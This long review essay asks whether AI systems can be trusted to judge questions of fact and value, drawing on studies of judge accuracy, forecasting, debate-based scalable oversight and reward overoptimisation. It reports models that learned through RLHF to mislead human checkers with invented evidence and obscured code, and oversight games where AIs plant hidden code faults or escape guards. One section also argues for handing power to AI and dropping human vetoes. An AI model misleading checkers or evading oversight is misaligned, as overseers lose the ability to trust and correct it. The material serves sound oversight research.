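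Giving people better advice might not be enough. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people who become convinced that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. Most people would probably ignore an AI system that told them to make sacrifices for wild animals. The delegation chain has a similar problem. If Maria does not care about animals and picks a delegate who shares her outlook, and each later delegate does the same, the chain could run for centuries without anyone correcting the mistake.

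Bentham's Bulldog thinks a world that followed a compromise among reasonable moral views might have less than a tenth of the value of one that followed the right values. A world that followed no particular moral views might have less than a tenth of that, or under 1% of the best. This is partly because plausible moral theories disagree sharply. A theory that counts only total welfare might favour filling space with huge numbers of barely happy people. That outcome could be worse than nothing under a theory on which an extra life improves the world only above a certain level of welfare.

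These figures are guesses. If the unguided world were worth half as much as the best one, the possible gain from handing over power would be much smaller relative to the risk of choosing the wrong systems.

The plan is to delay handing over power until the systems have met several conditions. First, people would need strong evidence that the systems had no hidden aims and were good at philosophy. The systems would also need to be far more intelligent than people, with stable preferences that changed only for good reasons and no wish to make their present values permanent. They would have to prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as those involved in running a company, and then advise people on larger ones for a time.

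One objection to letting AI systems decide is that people would lose their say in their own future. Bentham's Bulldog replies that refusing to share power with digital minds could deny a say to far more beings. Humans could also keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of space. Under that compromise, humans would probably still decide on Maria's housing law.

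People might prefer to take advice from AI systems while keeping a veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting an amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, which would only make his play worse. Prewitt draws the opposite conclusion from chess, arguing that players can trust a chess program because the rules define winning, whereas no such rules exist for values. If Maria vetoed a judge's decision to count tenants' dollars double, the outcome would not show which of them was right.

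The comparison works only if people can first establish that an AI system is as good at ethics as Carlsen is at chess. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying philosophers and designing tests of philosophical skill, but Prewitt considers these kinds of evidence circular. On Forethought's podcast, the interviewer Fin Moorhouse also doubted that systems could evaluate their own philosophical progress as well as the plan requires. Still, people who keep the veto have no proof that their own values are better, and past moral mistakes give them reason to doubt it.

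Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a compromise for a world with little time to prepare. AI systems would take over nearly all the work of managing the dangers of advanced AI, including strategic decisions, while people kept control of long-run questions such as how to govern Earth. People would still make the largest judgements of value, but the systems' own judgement would need to be trustworthy, because they would do philosophically difficult work that people could not effectively check, and their early decisions could limit what people were later able to choose.

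Bentham's Bulldog would prefer an early handover to be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. This would protect people from a bad choice of system only if they could still recognise that the choice was bad. If they had spent decades adopting the system's values, they might see no reason to take power back.

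## Does accuracy carry over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones?

Shulman's plan works only if a judge stays accurate on questions whose answers nobody can check. No experiment can measure this directly, because scoring a verdict requires a known answer. Researchers can instead test a judge on one kind of checkable question, then on another, and count the extra mistakes. They can also ask for verdicts before the answers exist and score them later. The results so far are best for things that have already happened, such as last year's rents, and very few cover anything like the state of a country in 2060.

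### Settling questions of fact

Bosse and colleagues used web-searching agents to settle 1,499 forecasting questions. The agents only had to find out what had happened. An expert checked a random sample of 100 questions and found four mistakes. The agents answered "yes" to one question when the answer was "no", and made the reverse mistake on another. They also answered two questions that the expert declared void because the data needed to settle them were unavailable.

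To turn four mistakes into an error rate, the researchers began by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Their estimate is then

(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 4.9%,

with a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 1.6% and 9.8%. This is a good result, since a system that always answered "no" would have been wrong about 29% of the time.

However, the 4.9% applies to questions chosen partly for being easy to settle. AI agents wrote 14,073 questions, and the researchers kept about one in nine. Among other requirements, a checking agent had to rate each question "very certainly" possible for an AI system to settle. A question about whether a housing law left a country better off would not have passed that filter.

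The agents also recognised only one of the three void questions in the sample, though three cases are too few to give a rate. The researchers think the likely cause is that Gemini 3 Pro, the model behind most of the verdicts, tends to rely on snippets in search results without checking whether the question's rules allow that source. A judge that fails to recognise void questions might well also answer questions that rest on a false premise, such as the 1880 physicist's question about how fast the Earth moves through the aether.

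### Forecasting

Bosse and colleagues also had AI systems forecast the answers. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which penalizes inaccurate probabilities, so lower is better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. A forecaster who gave every question a 29% chance of "yes", the actual share of "yes" answers, would have scored about 0.21.

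The more capable models forecast better, as one would expect from Shulman's plan. But Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked first, also judged the outcomes of most of the questions, so it may have made some of the same mistakes in both roles.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, lets people and AI systems compete on the same questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, people took the top two places in its spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, and a system from the startup Preseen came third. Luck plays a large part in these contests. Partway through the summer Cup, two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, but Preseen's entry had dropped to 40th.

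Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, estimates the underlying gap from a longer series of results. Top professionals score 36 on Metaculus's scale. He puts the best AI systems at about 31 in July 2026, by extending the trend for ordinary models and adding nine months of progress for software that guides a model through its research. At a gain of 0.9 points a month, they would catch up in

(36 − 31) / 0.9 ≈ 5.6 months,

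or around the end of 2026. Several people in the field told him that nine months was too little to add. His own summary is that the best systems and the best people are too close to tell apart, with the systems perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

Profits are a poorer guide to accuracy. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Even if that is true, an AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week, so it could earn far more than a person who forecasts equally well.

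Most of the questions in these contests are about events within a year or so. To test a longer-range forecast, Alexander asked two systems for the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and an expert human forecaster's was 5–10%. The three forecasts agree, but they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. The systems' forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement is working for such a treaty, was not persuaded. He thought the question was probably unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate, and pointed out that AI specialists have predicted the course of AI better than expert forecasters have. He also admitted that it looked bad to reject the systems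 the first time their forecasts seriously challenged his worldview. If no treaty comes, that would not settle the matter, because someone who gave it a 20% chance would also have expected no treaty.

Forecasting may also stop being a useful test of very capable judges. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI systems will not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, because these events depend so much on chance. If they are right, two systems could have nearly the same forecasting score even if one reasoned much better than the other. Alexander expects results from the next two years to show whether the prediction is right.

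### Judging before the outcome is known

An investor may have to wait years for returns to show whether an AI system makes good decisions, and even then luck can make the answer unclear. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) studied whether AI judges could assess the system's reasoning in the meantime.

Four AI systems received an hour of minute-by-minute cryptocurrency prices, a portfolio and limits on what they could do with it. They made a few trades and explained why. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then acted as judges, scoring 1,000 of these explanations from 1 to 5 on six criteria.

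The researchers decided in advance how much agreement they would require before reporting a ranking. They measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, in which a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts one-sixteenth as much as one between 1 and 5. They would publish the ranking if the average kappa across pairs of judges reached 0.4, and would publish no ranking if it fell below 0.2.

The judges easily passed, with an average of 0.72. All three put Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, and it stayed first without the scores that Claude itself had given. But the judges disagreed about the order of the other three systems, whose average scores were almost the same.

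They also agreed much less on one criterion, awareness of constraints, where kappa was 0.20. The researchers rewrote it so that full marks required explicit arithmetic on cash, position and borrowing. When GPT-5.5 rescored a sample of 120 explanations, the average on this criterion fell by 0.42 points and Qwen3 overtook Claude. Under the vaguer wording, systems had apparently earned marks for talking about the limits, whether or not they checked the numbers.

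The researchers had also planted 100 test explanations among the real ones. Fifty were long, confident and wrong, and fifty were correct but ran to about 60 words at most, each citing at least three features of the data. The three judges mostly agreed with one another, but they scored the short correct explanations almost as low as the long wrong ones, with averages of 1.54 and 1.44, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary explanations.

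Length alone cannot explain the planted explanations' low scores, although Chang and colleagues suggest that the judges penalise explanations shorter than about 60 words. About 84% of Gemini's ordinary explanations were that short, compared with 3% of GPT-5.5's, yet the two systems' average scores differed by less than 0.01. The planted explanations may have left out things the criteria required. Chang and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the judges disliked the style or wanted fuller coverage.

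The planted explanations could reveal the judges' faults because the researchers knew which ones were sound. For the other 1,000, the only evidence was the judges' agreement, since nobody compared the scores with what the trades earned. Chang and colleagues argue that a panel of human experts would be no better as a standard, because experts don't know the outcome either and may also be impressed by a polished memo. That is a good reason to test experts in the same way, but it doesn't show whether the explanations the judges scored highest led to better trades. Officials who use an AI to judge housing laws could run a similar check by sealing its verdicts on the first districts to get the new rules and comparing them with the results five years later.

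### Newer and harder material

An AI judging the distant future would face material unlike anything in its training. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a mild version of this problem in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. Developers often fine-tune a judge by training an existing model further on examples of good verdicts. Singh and colleagues did this with three models and three training methods, using pairs of answers to difficult maths problems, with one right answer and one wrong answer in each pair.

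The nine judges first assessed answers from older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and then answers from mostly newer models, which solved 42–50%. All nine did worse on the second set, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

This drop may have happened because the judges were out of date, or because a strong model's mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. So the researchers also trained judges on the stronger models' answers and compared both sets of judges on the same test. The retrained judges did better in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. One judge built on Llama 3.1 had lost 5.5 points on the stronger models' answers, and its retrained counterpart scored 7.0 points higher than it did on those answers.

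The judges also did worse on new questions. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they were less accurate on answers to questions held back from training than on fresh answers to training questions from the same collection, by as much as 10.2 points. A judge may do well on a familiar question partly because it has learned the answer, which would not help it judge the country of 2060.

These judges were fairly small and judged answers from models no newer than March 2025, so the numbers may not apply to the largest models of late 2026. The new questions were also the same kind of maths problem as the old ones, so the ten-point loss can't be used to estimate how much a judge would lose in moving from maths to housing policy.

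Singh and colleagues relate their work to two older lines of research. One is easy-to-hard generalisation, in which researchers train a model on easy tasks and test it on harder ones. This setup imitates a future in which people can reliably supervise only the easy tasks.

The other is weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. Researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, including the weaker model's mistakes, to see whether the strong model learns to do better than its teacher. The weak model plays the part of people supervising a system more capable than themselves. Suppose it is right on 60% of questions, the strong model would reach 90% if trained on correct labels, and it reaches 80% when trained on the weak model's labels. It has then recovered

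(80 − 60) / (90 − 60) ≈ 67%

of the gap. An evaluation simulator that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of it. Researchers can measure this only because they have the correct answers, which people supervising a judge of the housing law would not.

### From one kind of test to another

Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on three well-known tests, so we can see how closely skill at one kind of judging correlates with skill at another. In MT-Bench, the judge has to pick which of two answers human experts preferred. In JudgeBench, it has to pick the objectively correct answer, on subjects including mathematics and coding. In RewardBench, it has to pick the answer that the test's makers labelled as better.

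Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where its verdicts matched the labels 84% of the time, and second from last on JudgeBench, where they matched 66% of the time. The researchers placed only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro near the top of all three tests.

Ranked by their published kappa scores, the judges come in nearly the same order on JudgeBench and RewardBench, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 (1 would mean identical order). The correlation between JudgeBench and MT-Bench is only about 0.5. Skill at finding the correct answer therefore seems to carry over well between tests, while predicting what people prefer is partly a separate skill. Some of the difference may be chance, because the MT-Bench scores are so close together that small errors change the order.

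For the housing law, this suggests testing a judge separately on past disputes about facts and past disputes about values. A judge might be good at predicting how tenants and owners would vote but poor at working out how the law affected rents, or the reverse.

### Consistency and validity

All the studies so far have a way to mark at least some verdicts right or wrong. Consistency tests are easier to run because they don't need known correct verdicts. They usually vary the order or length of the two answers being compared.

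| What the researchers measured | Study | Largest effect | Smallest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean towards the answer in one position | Norman and colleagues | 19.2 percentage points (Qwen 3 8B) | 0.2 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places | *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | 32% (Qwen3-1.7B) | 11.7% (a MiniMax model) |
| Correlation between verdicts and the difference in length | Norman and colleagues | 0.010 (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.0004 (Minimax M2.7) |
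| Bias after adding meaningless padding | *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | 0.547 (Qwen3-1.7B) | About 0.13 (MiniMax models) |

The first two rows measure different things. A judge that favoured the first answer in some pairs and the second in equally many would show no overall lean, even though many of its verdicts depended on the order. A newer model can lean more than an older one, as GPT-5.4 leaned by 8.3 points and GPT-4o by 4.5. The effect can also depend on the language. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, reports that a small judge gave consistent verdicts on only 48% of Swahili items when the answers swapped places.

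The seemingly conflicting figures on length come from different tests. Norman and colleagues looked at ordinary answers that happened to differ in length, whereas the other researchers padded answers on purpose. Judges may ignore length in everyday use and still overrate answers padded to raise their scores. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of instructions and switched off the reasoning that some models do before answering, so they do not claim that length has stopped mattering.

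Judges also tend to become less consistent as questions get harder. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for this, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers rose from about 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer does not help much. On one difficult test, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one answer and 48.2% with the majority of five answers, because it tended to repeat its mistakes.

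Consistency tests miss judges that keep a verdict when it should change. Chen and colleagues found that the judges they tested mostly kept their verdicts when an edit changed the right answer, and that some edits were harder to catch than others. All of the edits made a scientific claim go further than its evidence. Some broadened the claim, for example by extending it from a method working in one river basin to it working in all of them. Others made the claim sound more certain, for example by deleting "may".

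The judges changed their verdicts after 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier such as "some", but after only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. Both figures count only edits that most of the human readers thought made the claim stronger. A judge with this weakness could easily miss the change from "the law may have lowered rents" to "the law lowered rents". Chen and colleagues could not give a comparable figure for length, because the readers disagreed about whether a padded sentence still made the same claim.

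In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges two identical copies of an answer, so the only sensible verdict was a tie. Two judges got this right on all 102 tasks, but so would a judge that called everything a tie. The researchers then replaced one copy with a worse answer and told the judges to apply a strict standard. One judge picked the better answer in 59% of cases and the other in 79%, and neither result met the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

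A judge can also pass overall while doing badly on one kind of task. In a further test with 485 tasks, another judge met both of the researchers' standards, but under the strict standard it picked the better answer in only 58 of 154 tasks about following precise instructions.

### When the answer key is missing or flawed

Judges can sometimes guess the right answers in these tests from surface features, such as an answer's length. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only such features, and these matched 55–67% of the labels in five public test sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. RewardBench's makers tried to stop judges from gaining by preferring longer answers, but they overcorrected, and the shorter answer is the right one in 59.7% of pairs. A judge can therefore get part of its score without understanding what it reads, and that part is no reason to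 trust it on the housing law.

Some statistics seem to need no answer key. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined one called KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate good answers from bad ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists, and its marks gave a KR-20 of 0.5223. Zhu also knew the correct marks, because he had written the answers to include or omit particular points. Those marks gave a KR-20 of 0.5231.

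The judge marked 4.7% of the points wrongly, but the statistic was almost the same as a perfect marker's. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu could move the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers varied in quality. The judge's fault showed only when its marks were compared with the correct ones. It gave credit for 10.4% of the points that answers had left out, but missed just 0.1% of the points they had made.

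## Can people and weaker models tell when a stronger judge is wrong?

Officials who consult a judge more capable than they are will have no answer key like Zhu's. Researchers imitate their position by giving a checker less information or ability than the system it checks, while keeping the right answers to themselves. They can then count how often the checker accepts a wrong answer. (Papers on debate call the checker the judge.)

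*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this test. People who answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or people working alone. Later experiments are harsher tests because researchers instruct some systems to argue for a wrong answer.

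Most of these studies compare debate with two baselines. In one, the checker answers unaided. In the other, called consultancy, the checker hears from a single AI adviser. The researchers usually assign the adviser an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time.

### When the stronger side has read the text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a language model a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words and a question with two possible answers. Each copy argued for a different answer over three rounds, in at most 150 words a round. The checkers could not read the story, but software showed them which quotations came from it.

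Models acting as checkers were right 48% of the time unaided, 54% with one adviser and 76% after a debate. People were right 60%, 78% and 88% of the time. A model that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed

(76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) ≈ 63%

of the gap for the model checkers.

The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the most convincing one. This helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, so the checkers became more accurate. When the researchers did the same for a lone adviser, the checkers became less accurate.

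In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with four models as checkers. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could see an article containing the answer. On those tasks, debate helped every checker except the weakest, but all four did better when given the article than with debate.

Debate made little difference on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the debaters had no extra information. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate than unaided, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and the weakest checker did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

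A debater can easily supply a fact that the checker lacks. It quotes the sentence that answers the question, the software confirms that the quotation is genuine, and the checker only has to understand it. If the debater's only advantage is better reasoning, the checker has already seen everything relevant but can't tell sound steps from unsound ones. It needs that same skill to assess the debater's criticisms.

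Suppose an official is checking a claim about the housing law. If Bob shows her a page of the rent register she had not read, she can see at once that the claim is wrong. But if he says one line of a million-line simulation counts some migrants twice, she can look at the line and still not know whether he is right.

Checkers who have not read the text also start with accuracy close to chance, which leaves them more room to improve. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on verified quotations, without which a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct. Verified quotations can't settle what rents would have been without the housing law, because there is no record of that to quote.

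Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to what officials would face. Checkers were about equally likely to accept that answer whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, checkers caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some of the right ones.

### When the stronger side only reasons better

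*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports better results on programming problems and abstract visual puzzles, where the checker sees the whole problem. One model proposes an answer and a critic says whether it agrees. The researchers compared this with a checker that hears only the proposer, using a score that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally.

The critic improved the checkers' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In one of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles, while its checker, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%. The critic raised Flash's score as a checker by 14 points.

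For a critic to help, it seems that it must be better than the checker at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the checker must test what the critic says instead of just noting it. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the checker, and the checkers did much less testing of their own once a critic had commented. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

These results show that debate can help even when nobody hides any information. But flaws in programs and puzzle solutions can be easy to check. A critic can name an input on which the program fails, or an example that the puzzle solution does not fit, and the checker can confirm it without being able to solve the problem. A critic who says that an economist compared the country with the wrong neighbours cannot offer such a simple check.

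Weak checkers may do better when AI advisers collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The weakest checkers did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The method could be risky if both advisers make the same mistake, because they would have no disagreement to resolve.

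In all these experiments, researchers told models to debate but did not train them to do it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, rewarding it in each role for convincing a weaker checker. At its best, the model solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% when they trained it without a critic and 77.3% when they rewarded it for answers known to be right.

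The two-point gain is small. The greater benefit was that the checker could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer than it could without a critic. This worked only when the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

### When checkers already hold a view

People who consult a judge about a housing law will often already have an opinion on it, unlike a checker who knows nothing about a story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific mainstream on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. Participants judged factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, before and after hearing from AI systems.

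Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar test with 507 people and several AI models. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half the people started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

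The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after the checkers heard the arguments. The AI models in the table were not assigned a belief.

| Checkers | Study | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging COVID-19 claims | Rahman and colleagues | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |
| People judging unfamiliar science | Carro and colleagues | 51.3 → 48.8 | 41.3 → 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Carro and colleagues | Not tested | 84.9 → 90.4 |
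| Claude Sonnet 4 | Carro and colleagues | 84.4 → 76.6 | 85.3 → 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small model | Carro and colleagues | Not tested | 72.3 → 47.5 |

People's judgments improved after debates in both studies, and in the COVID-19 study the sceptics improved as much as everyone else. But the people judging unfamiliar science finished less than eight points above chance. They also started ten points lower than the group who heard one adviser, so they had more mistakes to correct.

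The models probably knew many of the facts from their training. If a checker is right 85% of the time before a debate, the debate has few mistakes to correct and many right answers to overturn. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy after debates could also be due to chance, but Gemma's is too large for that. These results are a reason for caution about any plan to replace human checkers with cheaper AI ones.

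One option is for officials to act only on verdicts that checkers feel sure of. In Khan and colleagues' debates, people who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. Carro and colleagues used the same cut-off and found 74% accuracy. The accuracy of confident checkers therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of question.

Using more checkers can also help. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question after a debate did not improve accuracy further.

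Copies of one model tend to make correlated errors, and discussion could make them even more likely to settle on a wrong answer. The researchers set up panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave some copies true general beliefs and others false ones. Copies in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, members in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

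### How the odds change as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly checking fails as the checked system becomes more capable. They used four games in which a guard tries to stop or catch an opponent. Each model received one rating as a guard and another as an opponent, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H, then

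P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the guard a 50% chance, and a guard rated 400 points lower has a chance of 1/11, or about 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model cannot play any better. The slopes of the guards' and opponents' lines show which side gains more from extra ability.

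From these lines they estimated how often a guard would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly killing them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two systems have argued | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
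| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is hardly better than the 50% a checker would get by guessing, although debate looks by far the safest. The trend with capability is more hopeful, because stronger models judged debates better, while a debater's ability barely affected its chance of winning. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the opponent more than the guard, mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked. They were no better at concealing it.

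The estimates already account for successive rounds of oversight, in which each model checks a somewhat stronger one, as on the ladder of evaluators. Every round has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each round.

Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first guard, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Suppose also that the game favours guards, so that a guard is rated 400 points above an opponent of equal general ability. One round then succeeds 50% of the time. With two rounds of 200 points each, every round succeeds 76% of the time, and the chance that both do is

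0.76² ≈ 58%.

With four rounds, the success rate falls back to 52%. If the game gives guards no advantage, the rate is 9% with one round and 6% with two. Adding rounds helps only if the guard starts with an advantage, and even then, too many rounds can lower the success rate.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. The games are simple, the opponents were deceptive only because they were instructed to be, and the results extend straight lines fitted to models from 2025 or earlier. Engels and colleagues also note that real rounds may affect one another. For example, if a fault missed in one round made the next guard worse at its job, multiplying the chances would overstate the guards' success.

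### Being persuaded and being misled

The COVID-19 experiment measured how often a lone adviser changed people's minds and how often the adviser misled them. People who were wrong switched to the right answer 74.7% of the time when the adviser correctly contradicted them, and people who were right switched to the wrong answer 50.7% of the time when the adviser wrongly contradicted them.

So the adviser was more persuasive when it was right. But because people started out right more often than wrong, it misled them in 71 sessions and corrected them in 62. Among people with mainstream views who began with the right answer, only about 13% gave it up after a debate, compared with 36% after hearing one adviser.

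In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). This was true even when the human experts chose their issues, did research beforehand and could win £1,000 bonuses.

AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which also found that much of the persuasive effect came from facts but disagreed about how much tailoring a message to its reader helps.

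A system that persuades people with accurate facts does not mislead them, but a checker who receives forty claims in a minute cannot examine them all and may miss false ones. The debates that helped people judge stories and unfamiliar science had strict word limits, which removed much of the advantage of making many claims. Their results may not show how well people would judge if a system could write as much as it liked.

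*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that models can mislead people without anyone intending it. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using automatic rewards that imitated human approval. People then had three minutes to check each answer about a passage, or ten minutes to check each program.

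After training, the model's answers about passages won approval from people 6 to 9 percentage points more often, and its programs 14 points more often, but the share that was correct barely changed. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards.

The reading models learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tend to try. The researchers had rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests available because they had noticed that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

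Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers by probing the model's internal workings. The same method had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but here it did no better than chance. A method that finds planted deception may therefore miss deception that arises by accident, which weakens the case for trusting interpretability methods based on their success with planted examples.

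The models were small and dated from 2023, and people with more time would have caught more mistakes. But a time limit is a reasonable stand-in for a gap in ability, because officials checking a very capable judge also couldn't examine everything it relied on. A similar pattern appeared in the 2026 experiment on mathematics, which used an AI checker instead of people. Without a critic, the checker's approval rose while the solver's accuracy fell.

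### When the dispute is about values

Every experiment described here that measured a checker's accuracy used questions with right answers. The COVID-19 study comes closest to a political dispute, but its claims were factual and experts had checked them against scientific papers. The results therefore suggest that debate might help an official find out whether rents fell, but they do not show that it would help her decide how much a tenant's loss should count against an owner's gain.

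Carro and colleagues cite an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, that used subjective questions. According to its title, AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. The study also found that speaking second can give a debater an advantage. These findings concern what persuades a checker, but because the questions had no right answers, researchers cannot tell whether persuasion made the checker's judgments more accurate.

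The 2026 paper on debate training warns that value judgements may be harder for an AI to check than mathematics, because the AI may be less able to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one. An argument about fairness may contain nothing like a calculation error for a critic to point to.

Researchers could still measure some kinds of misleading persuasion. Suppose a debate leads an official to give more weight to tenants, and as a result she now supports the housing law. If Alice persuaded her with an invented study of evicted families, researchers could tell the official that the study was false and see whether she returned to her earlier view. But Alice might have said only true things and described the families more vividly than Bob described the pensioners. Researchers could then judge whether Alice had misled the official only if they had a standard for deciding which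 weighting was better.

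## Do verdicts stay accurate when systems are trained to satisfy the judge?

Researchers usually test a judge on answers that nobody wrote or picked to get a high score from it. But people also use judges to pick the best of many plans, or to train the systems that write them. Both uses favour plans that the judge overrates, so a judge that is accurate on ordinary plans can do much worse on these.

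Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 plans for carrying out the housing law. The judge scores 995 of them correctly, and only one of these, a sound plan, gets the top score. The other five would do harm, but the judge gives them the top score too. If officials pick a plan at random, the chance of getting one of those five is 0.5%. If they pick at random from the plans with the top score, the chance is 5/6, or about 83%.

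Officials could also draw some of the plans at random and take the best of those.

| Plans the judge scores | Chance that the top-scoring plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 83% |

The judge is the same in every row. An auditor who checked 100 of its scores at random would have a 59% chance of finding no mistakes. Training on the judge's scores can have the same effect as choosing from a very large number of plans, because it makes the system write more plans like the ones that scored well.

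### How the true score rises and then falls

Once people aim at a measure, it stops being a good measure. This general problem is known as Goodhart's law. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how it applies to language models. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model (a model that scores answers) in place of human raters. They trained other reward models to imitate its preferences and used these as judges.

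They applied the judges in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a system writes n answers and the judge picks one. In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores change the system itself. The researchers measured how far each method moved the system from its starting point by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n selection,

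d² = log n − (n − 1)/n,

so d is about 1.2 for the best of 10 answers and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. The gain R in the true score, meaning the score from the large model, fitted these formulas:

- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

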